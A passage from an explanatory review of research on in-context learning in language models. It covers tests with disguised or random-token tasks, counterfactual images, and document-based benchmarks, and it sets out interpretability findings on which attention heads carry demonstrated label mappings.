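De Wynter also replaced the words of the task descriptions with random words and kept the examples. Accuracy was much lower at first, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with proper descriptions. This is better evidence that the models were using the examples, because the description no longer contained the rule.

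Another of his checks is harder to explain. When every example had a negative label, GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high as with the ordinary mixture. If the test items were still balanced, as in the main experiment, then examples of only one class were enough for GPT-4o to reach its usual accuracy. It may have got the rule from the written descriptions, in which case the labelled examples contributed less to its ordinary accuracy than they appear to.

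De Wynter tested robustness with additional test sets that differed more and more from the examples in the prompt. In the parity task he changed the probabilities used to generate the strings, and in the maze tasks he changed properties such as the size of the maze. Accuracy fell on average with every main type of prompt. It fell most steeply when the model reasoned in steps, with an average slope of −1.4 compared with −0.4 for examples alone, but the slope for reasoning in steps varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

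De Wynter also argues that models should perform similarly on similar tasks, but they did not. A machine that reads its input once and has no memory beyond a fixed number of states can in principle both find "abcabb" in a string and check the moves through a maze, yet the models' accuracy on these two tasks differed by 31 points. He concludes that in-context learning is real learning but not robust, since the models pick up regularities in the prompt rather than the underlying rule. He tested four models from 2023 and 2024 and left out models with built-in reasoning, which he expects to do better.

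His tasks are also more familiar than the strings they use. Counting zeros modulo two and checking whether a string is a reversal are standard exercises in computer science, so a model could recognise the rule from a few examples and apply it to new symbols. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with controlled training data, training a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and testing it on others. The model struggled with the new functions and, as the Bayesian account predicts, seemed to choose from those it had learned in training. This suggests that success on unfamiliar strings may still depend on familiar rules.

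### Random tokens

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used tasks with almost no meaningful content. Four of the six tasks consist of randomly chosen tokens, so the exact sequences almost certainly did not appear in training. The researchers tested the ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and several Llama 3 models, using 1,000 items per task.

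In the simplest task, a sequence of random tokens appears once, followed by other random tokens. The sequence then repeats up to its last token, which the model has to supply. With ten-token sequences, the Pythia model with 70 million weights got 4.8% right, the 160-million model got 51.8%, and the 410-million model got 99.3%. Because the tokens are random, a model can't do this by remembering training text, but it only has to copy from the prompt.

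Another task is closer to a few-shot classification test. Each demonstration is a string of random tokens with a label, and the label depends on which of two target tokens the string contains. Pythia-12B scored 99.4% when the strings contained no distracting tokens and 66.9% when they contained ten, which is not very far above guessing between two labels. The models could learn a mapping they had never seen, provided the relevant feature was easy to find.

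In the third kind of task, the model must give the word at a certain position in a list. Each demonstration lists four random words and then repeats one of them, always from the same position.

| Position of the right word | Pythia-12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Picking one of the four words at random would score 25%. Pythia-12B scored about the same on the middle positions, so it learned "repeat the first word" and "repeat the last word" but hardly "repeat the second". These rules are equally simple to state, and the demonstrations showed each one equally clearly. Some rules are evidently much easier for the models to learn than others. In Bayesian terms, training gave "first" and "last" a higher prior.

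Accuracy also depended on which tokens the models had to copy. Niu and colleagues repeated the copying task with tokens from different parts of the vocabulary list, using a token's position as a rough guide to how common it is, since common tokens tend to be added first. The larger Pythia models copied common whole words correctly 98.6% to 99.9% of the time, but did worse as the tokens became rarer. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between a token's position in the list and accuracy was −0.76.

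A program that copied whatever came next would work equally well on any tokens, so Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor the execution of a symbolic algorithm. It generalises to new sequences, but its reliability depends on training. Their evidence is strong for copying. It affects how to interpret tests with disguised inputs, because a model may do badly on unusual text even if it can learn the rule.

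The two remaining tasks reintroduce prior knowledge. One is word-for-word translation. In the other, the model must imagine that two countries have exchanged capitals. If Canada and Germany switch, Canada's capital is Berlin, and the model has to add that Germany's is Ottawa. "Ottawa" does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to recall it as Canada's real capital and assign it to Germany. A correct answer in this task requires both knowledge from training and information in the prompt.

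### Three-legged peacocks

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which prior knowledge conflicts with evidence in images. The Princeton team showed a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, an image of a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs were visible. The model answered "2", the usual number for a bird. After demonstrations with other animals, including a dog with five legs, it answered "3".

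They built five tasks of this kind: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each task had three settings. The simple setting used abstract pictures that suggest no particular answer. The no-prior setting also removed clues from the question by calling the object a "target object" instead of naming it. The complex setting used recognisable objects, with 650 images in which the usual answer was right and 510 counterfactual images, such as the three-legged peacock, in which it was wrong.

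The demonstrations were balanced across the possible answers and, where possible, between ordinary and counterfactual images. The team tested prompts with up to 32 demonstrations, and compared 16 with none to measure the gains on the complex setting:

| Model | Gain on counterfactual images | Gain on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 27.2 points | 2.9 points |

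If the demonstrations had only shown the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. But accuracy on ordinary images was already close to its maximum, so the difference between the columns exaggerates the contrast. It is more convincing that accuracy rose so much on counterfactual images and fell so little on ordinary ones, because a model that had simply learned to avoid the usual answer would have done worse on ordinary images. Counting did show some loss of this kind, with accuracy on ordinary images falling by 6 to 7 points in the two larger models.

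The team argue that the demonstrations produced the 27-point gain mostly by leading the models to use an ability they already had. They tested this by blocking the parts of the image that the model represented as "peacock" or another prior cue, without giving any demonstrations. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Hiding information can't teach a model to count, so the model must already have had that ability.

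Demonstrations helped much less when the model's underlying ability was weak. The researchers made 450 simple pictures, each with 8 to 16 shapes, for which prior knowledge suggests no answer. The effect of demonstrations varied with the number of shapes, and the model did worse with demonstrations than without them on pictures of 10 or 15 shapes.

This makes beating a misleading prior a less clear sign of learning. With swapped labels, the prompt's rule contradicts the usual one, so a model has to learn at least the reversal from the pairs. With a three-legged peacock, the right answer is in the picture, and the demonstrations need only make clear that the question is about this bird and not birds in general. That is closer to task recognition than to learning a new mapping.

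### Learning from documents

A prompt can also teach a model something new without any labelled pairs. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test this. It has 500 contexts, each a document or collection of material, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Experts created the contexts by inventing material, altering existing facts, or using obscure or very recent sources. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under its laws. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens, and graders check each answer against an average of 16.6 requirements.

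Removing the context shows how much a model could have done from prior knowledge. Without it, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the context, the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These results date from the benchmark's release in February 2026, and later models may well have done better.

The gap between under 1% and 23.7% is hard to attribute to anything but the documents. But it doesn't measure learning from demonstrations, because the documents state most of the rules outright, so a model mostly has to read carefully and follow instructions rather than infer rules from examples. Failures are also hard to interpret, because Dou and colleagues traced many errors to models ignoring the material or having trouble with long inputs. One category is more like a few-shot test, because the model has to find patterns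 in experimental data or work within a simulated environment. The average success rate in that category was lower, at 11.8%.

### The price of a new task

A right answer on a newer task is easier to attribute to the prompt, but newer tasks are less like what few-shot benchmarks measure. The Slack messages are a good test of whether a model can learn from labelled pairs, but they don't show how it gets 90% on film reviews, where it may answer from its prior. Coded reviews are closer to the benchmark, though the model can still use the words that remain readable, and the task has little practical use.

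Once a benchmark is public, later models may train on it, and its tasks gradually become tests of prior knowledge rather than in-context learning.

The insurer from the earlier example doesn't face this trade-off. Its letters are private and its sorting rule has never been published, so the letters it wants a model to sort also make a clean test. If the labels are only "class 4" and "class 7" and the model does better than guessing on letters that were not in the prompt, it must have learned from the examples at least which kind of letter gets which label. A high score on a public benchmark can't show in advance that the model will do this.

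## Evidence from inside the model

All the tests described so far change the prompt and score the answers, but researchers who have a model's weights can also study how it computes an answer. If different parts of the network carry the demonstrated mapping and the ordinary meaning of the label words, researchers may be able to measure what each part contributes to the answer.

### Switching parts off and moving their outputs

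A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt, and each layer adds to these lists. Only attention heads move information from one token to another. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the token's list. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. The list at the last token determines the answer, so anything the model uses from the demonstrations has to reach that token through attention heads.

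Ablation means switching off part of the model, usually by replacing that part's output with its average over many prompts. If the model then does worse, it was using that part. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the label of one review. The researcher copies one part's output from the first run into the second. If the answer moves towards the first run's answer, the part carries some of the difference between the prompts. Both methods need a control, because changing any twenty attention heads might disrupt the network, so researchers usually repeat the procedure on heads picked at random.

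### Label words and the right label

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues distinguished. They tested six open models with 3 to 34 billion weights on seven classification datasets, using eight demonstrations per prompt.

Each word in a model's vocabulary has its own direction in the space of these lists, and the model scores a word by how far the last token's list points that way. The directions for "positive" and "negative" span a plane. If $a$ is a head's output at the last token, $a_{\text{plane}}$ the part of it that lies in this plane, and $u$ the direction of a label word, the two scores are

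$$\text{recognition} = \lVert a_{\text{plane}} \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{a \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert a_{\text{plane}} \rVert}$$

An attention head has a high recognition score if its output lies strongly in the plane of the label words, whichever label it favours. It has a high learning score if, within that plane, its output points towards the right label and away from the wrong one. Yang and colleagues summed each head's scores over 50 prompts per dataset and took the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 of each type in Llama3-8B.

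Switching off the recognition heads in Llama3-8B cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Switching off the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. So the recognition heads get the model to answer with a permitted label, and the learning heads help it choose the right one.

This division differs from Pan and colleagues' distinction, in which a model that recognises a task then answers it correctly from its prior. Yang and colleagues count choosing the right label as learning even if the choice comes entirely from the prior. A model that learned everything about reviews in training would still need heads that push towards "positive" when the review is favourable, and those heads would get high learning scores. The heads' attention is consistent with this, since the learning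 heads attend mostly to the words of the query and the recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations.

Three tests with altered prompts address this problem, with mixed success. In one, Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstrations, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI". Switching off the learning heads then made almost no difference. If those heads merely expressed the model's own opinion of the query, they should still have helped, because the labels still indicated the task. The result suggests that the learning heads normally depend on readable demonstrations, unless the scrambled text stopped the model from judging the query at all.

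When numbers replaced the label words, switching off the learning heads hurt performance about as much as before. However, "0" always stood for negative and "1" for positive, an association that Pan and colleagues found models already have.

Switching off the learning heads raised accuracy when the labels were swapped, but Yang and colleagues' description leaves unclear whether the original or the swapped labels counted as correct. If the original labels counted, the heads had been carrying the swapped rule from the prompt, which suggests that they learn from the demonstrations. If the swapped labels counted, the heads had been carrying the usual meaning of the words, which was now misleading, and this suggests that they don't.

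In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, they averaged each recognition head's output over 50 few-shot prompts and inserted the sum of these averages into the model while it processed a prompt with no demonstrations. In most of the models this raised accuracy to about the few-shot level. The inserted sum was the same for every query, so it couldn't contain the answer to any particular one, and the model must have classified each query itself once it had the signal to answer with a label. This is good evidence that much of the gain from demonstrations in ordinary classification tests comes from recognising the task. Outputs from the learning heads helped less, except in the two Qwen models, where they helped equally.

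### How a model answers "foo"

Gao and Gao start from prompts with invented labels. Their main model is Qwen3-4B, with checks on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their format, the film-review prompt would be:

```
A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. -> foo
Two hours I will never get back. -> bar
The cast is superb and the script crackles. -> foo
Dull from the first scene to the last. -> bar
I laughed all the way home. ->
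```

They measure the model's preference by the margin, which for this prompt is

$$\text{margin} = \ln P(\text{foo}) - \ln P(\text{bar})$$

The margin is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 1 nat means the model gives "foo" about 2.7 times the probability of "bar", and a margin of 2 nats means about 7.4 times. A negative margin means the model gives the wrong label the higher probability.

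In their account, Qwen3-4B reaches its answer as follows:

1. At each label word, about twenty heads in the middle layers attend back to the preceding sentence and add its class to the label's list of numbers. The first "foo" then carries both its own identity and the information that it followed praise.
2. At the final arrow, two heads write the class of the query, which is also praise.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, compare the query's class with the class stored at each label. They copy the labels that match, here the two instances of "foo".
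4. A gate controls the readers. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no label.
5. About two dozen brake heads push down the score of the most recent label, here "bar".

The evidence for the first step comes from copying attention heads' "keys" and "values" separately. Keys help select where a head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reversed the model's answer, and the values at the label words in layers 21–29 carried 86% of this effect. Changing one demonstration's sentence to the other class also shifted the answer, and the keys at the label words in the same layers carried 82% of that effect. So the heads copy the label, and the sentence's class determines whether they do.

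The table shows other interventions in Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao chose their groups of readers and brakes using one set of prompts and tested the groups on another.

| Intervention | Change in margin | Same treatment of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off twenty readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Switch off 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Copy the output of the two query heads from a prompt whose query has the other class | −0.53 | under 0.05 either way |

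The last figure is 40% of the full effect of changing the query's class, which was −1.33 nats.

One experiment tested the link between the demonstrations and the readers by changing the class of one demonstration's sentence, then copying only the output of twenty readers from the changed run into the original one. In Qwen3-4B, with rare words as labels, this moved the margin by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the 1.80 nats that the whole change produced. The other 40% took routes that the experiment didn't identify. With labels like "foo" and "bar", the readers' share was 57%. The readers accounted for the entire effect in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama. In those two models, sixteen random heads moved the margin by at most 0.16 nats.

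Readers favour recent labels, and without the brakes the model preferred whichever label came last. Models may differ in how well readers and brakes balance each other, which might explain why, in ordinary tests, GPT-3 tended to repeat the latest label while Qwen2.5 models tended to shift away from it.

The gate matters when there are very few examples. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label repeated, one of the strongest reader heads put 91% of its attention on the first token. Artificially adding the gate signal cut this to 37%. The early detector heads account for only about half of the signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from.

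### Looking up a class the model already has

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval. The model classifies each sentence, stores the class with the label, and looks up the query's class to find its label. They found no step that resembles fitting a rule to the examples. The retrieval process is close to the "recognise, then relabel" strategy that could pass Pan and colleagues' test with meaningless labels.

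The lookup fails if the model doesn't represent the relevant class. The model never learned to sort words by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, to sort them by their third letter, or to apply rules about digits, no matter how many demonstrations it saw. A linear probe could not detect any of these classes in the model's activations at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao inserted a class signal by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the mechanism could use a class once it was present. They describe the link between readable classes and successful learning as a correlation.

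The class doesn't have to be a familiar concept. In some of their prompts, the sentences are strings of invented words, and the label depends on whether the words end in "-om" or "-ak". A few-shot prompt might therefore work for an insurer's private sorting rule if the insurer's letters differ in a way that the model's internal numbers already reflect. Before writing any prompt, staff with an open model could check this by training a simple classifier on those numbers to separate class 4 from class 7.

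The readers also help explain a disagreement about induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed. Yang and colleagues found that these heads overlap strongly with their recognition heads, while Gao and Gao describe their readers as induction heads that match on class. Both can be right, because a head that copies every label in the prompt makes "foo" and "bar" more likely than other words, while a head that attends more to labels with a matching class also helps choose between them.

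### Ordinary label words

Most few-shot tests use labels with meanings, so Gao and Gao wrote the same twelve-demonstration prompts with the natural words for each class, such as "animal" and "food", and again with those words swapped. They scored both versions by the rule in the demonstrations. Word meaning adds to the margin in the natural version and subtracts from it in the swapped one. Calling the two margins $N$ and $S$, the parts due to the demonstrations ($R$) and to word meaning ($P$) are therefore

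$$R = \frac{N + S}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{N - S}{2}$$

For Qwen3-4B, $N$ was 5.40 nats and $S$ was 0.35, so $R$ was about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5. On the average prompt, either part would be enough. Word meaning alone would make the right label about 12 times as likely as the wrong one, and the demonstrations alone would make it about 18 times as likely. This model's correct answers on an ordinary test therefore tend to have two sufficient causes, so removing one may hardly change its accuracy.

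The two parts take largely different routes through the network. To show this, Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified and switched off all others at the final arrow. The heads from the "foo" and "bar" experiments preserved only a quarter to a half of $R$. They then searched on the natural-label prompts and added 110 heads in Qwen3-4B, mostly readers and brakes, for a total of 189. The expanded sets preserved nearly all of $R$ in Qwen3-4B and more than 80% in the other two models. Natural labels involve the same kinds of heads, but many more of them.

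Word meaning depended much more on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Switching off most of the MLPs worsened results by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with invented ones. The separation isn't complete. If $P$ came entirely from outside the parts that Gao and Gao kept, switching off the rest should have removed it, but by one of their two methods it rose by 2.8 nats. They attribute the rise to switching off other brake heads, which normally suppress word meaning. They had also left some late MLPs running, which could have supplied it.

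### From 0.6 to 8 billion weights

Gao and Gao repeated the measurements on four sizes of the Qwen3 family. All margins are in nats.

| Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with "foo" and "bar" | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with swapped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations (R) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
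| Part that follows word meaning (P) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

Both parts grew with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grew faster. When the labels were swapped, the smallest model had no clear preference, while the largest favoured the demonstrated label by almost three to one. This is the size effect reported in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, on a smaller scale and within one family of models. The readers, brakes and gate were all present at 0.6 billion weights, so the larger models followed swapped labels because the balance between existing parts changed. The combined effect of the heads that suppress word meaning also grew with model size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats.

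In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning made both R and P more than 2.5 times as large, raising them to 7.30 and 6.75, but barely changed their ratio. By contrast, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM followed swapped labels much less than PaLM did. One model is too few to tell whether newer training methods have a different effect.

### Separating the task from its format

Demonstrations show a model both the task and the prompt's layout. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model stores the two separately. The tests gave Llama-3-8B twelve demonstrations of a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital.

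At layer 30, near the end of the network, the model represents the last token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tang and colleagues found the 73 directions in this list that varied most closely with the answers, then copied only those directions from a run with good demonstrations into a run without good demonstrations. This raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap to the 66.0% reached with good demonstrations. Copying the other 4,023 directions left accuracy at 40.0%.

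To separate task from format, researchers wrote five relations in three layouts: symbols, full sentences, and questions with answers. They used a silhouette score to measure how well the model's internal states clustered by relation or by layout. The score is near 1 for tight, distinct clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap.

| Part of the internal state | Clustering by relation | Clustering by layout |
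|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 directions | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| The selected directions | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| The remaining directions | 0.022 | 0.173 |

The selected directions therefore represent which relation the prompt is about, almost regardless of its layout. This fits the idea that demonstrations have two separable effects. But no demonstration contains the capital that the query asks for, so the model must have learned that fact in training, and this result is evidence about recognising a task.

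The 78.8% is harder to interpret because Tang and colleagues chose the directions using the answer words, and the good run had the same query as the one they repaired. The copied numbers could have contained the answer, such as "Paris", along with the instruction to name a capital. A control with directions from an unrelated task shows that copying just any 73 directions doesn't work, but it doesn't rule out that the answer was copied. The remaining directions also carry some useful information. In a separate experiment, adding the changes that demonstrations caused in those directions to a zero-shot run gave 39% accuracy with one demonstration and 58% with twelve, compared with 51% and about 66% for the selected directions.

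### How far the evidence reaches

These methods are somewhat circular. Yang and colleagues picked heads whose output favours the right label, then found that removing them hurts accuracy. Gao and Gao identified readers and brakes by their effects when labels, sentences or heads changed. Testing the groups on new prompts guards against heads chosen by chance, but it can't show that a model follows altered labels using the same ability it uses on an ordinary test. If a large model follows swapped labels by detecting the reversal and inverting its usual judgement, heads found using swapped labels might have little effect on a normal film-review prompt.

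Results can also depend on how researchers switch off an attention head. Gao and Gao first replaced head outputs with those from a prompt that, in some tests, had the opposite labels. This injected the wrong rule, and correcting the mistake reversed one of their results for SmolLM3.

The detailed account covers short sentences, two labels and at most twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao's formula for how much attention each reader head gives to matching labels failed when they tried eighteen demonstrations. Each head turned out to give matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention. One gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine. If this holds for longer prompts, it might help explain why Kossen and colleagues' models levelled off as the number of swapped examples increased. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models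 because their weights aren't public.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by training a small network from scratch, because they then know exactly which tasks it has seen. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They could then test each network on chains outside the set.

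Like the networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on urns, these networks recalled known chains when there were few to memorise. When there were many, they predicted from the sequence itself, which also worked on new chains. The two strategies used different circuits. The network that recalled known chains pooled information from the whole sequence into a summary, which adjusted its later layers. The network that learned from the sequence used an induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current state and the states that had followed them.
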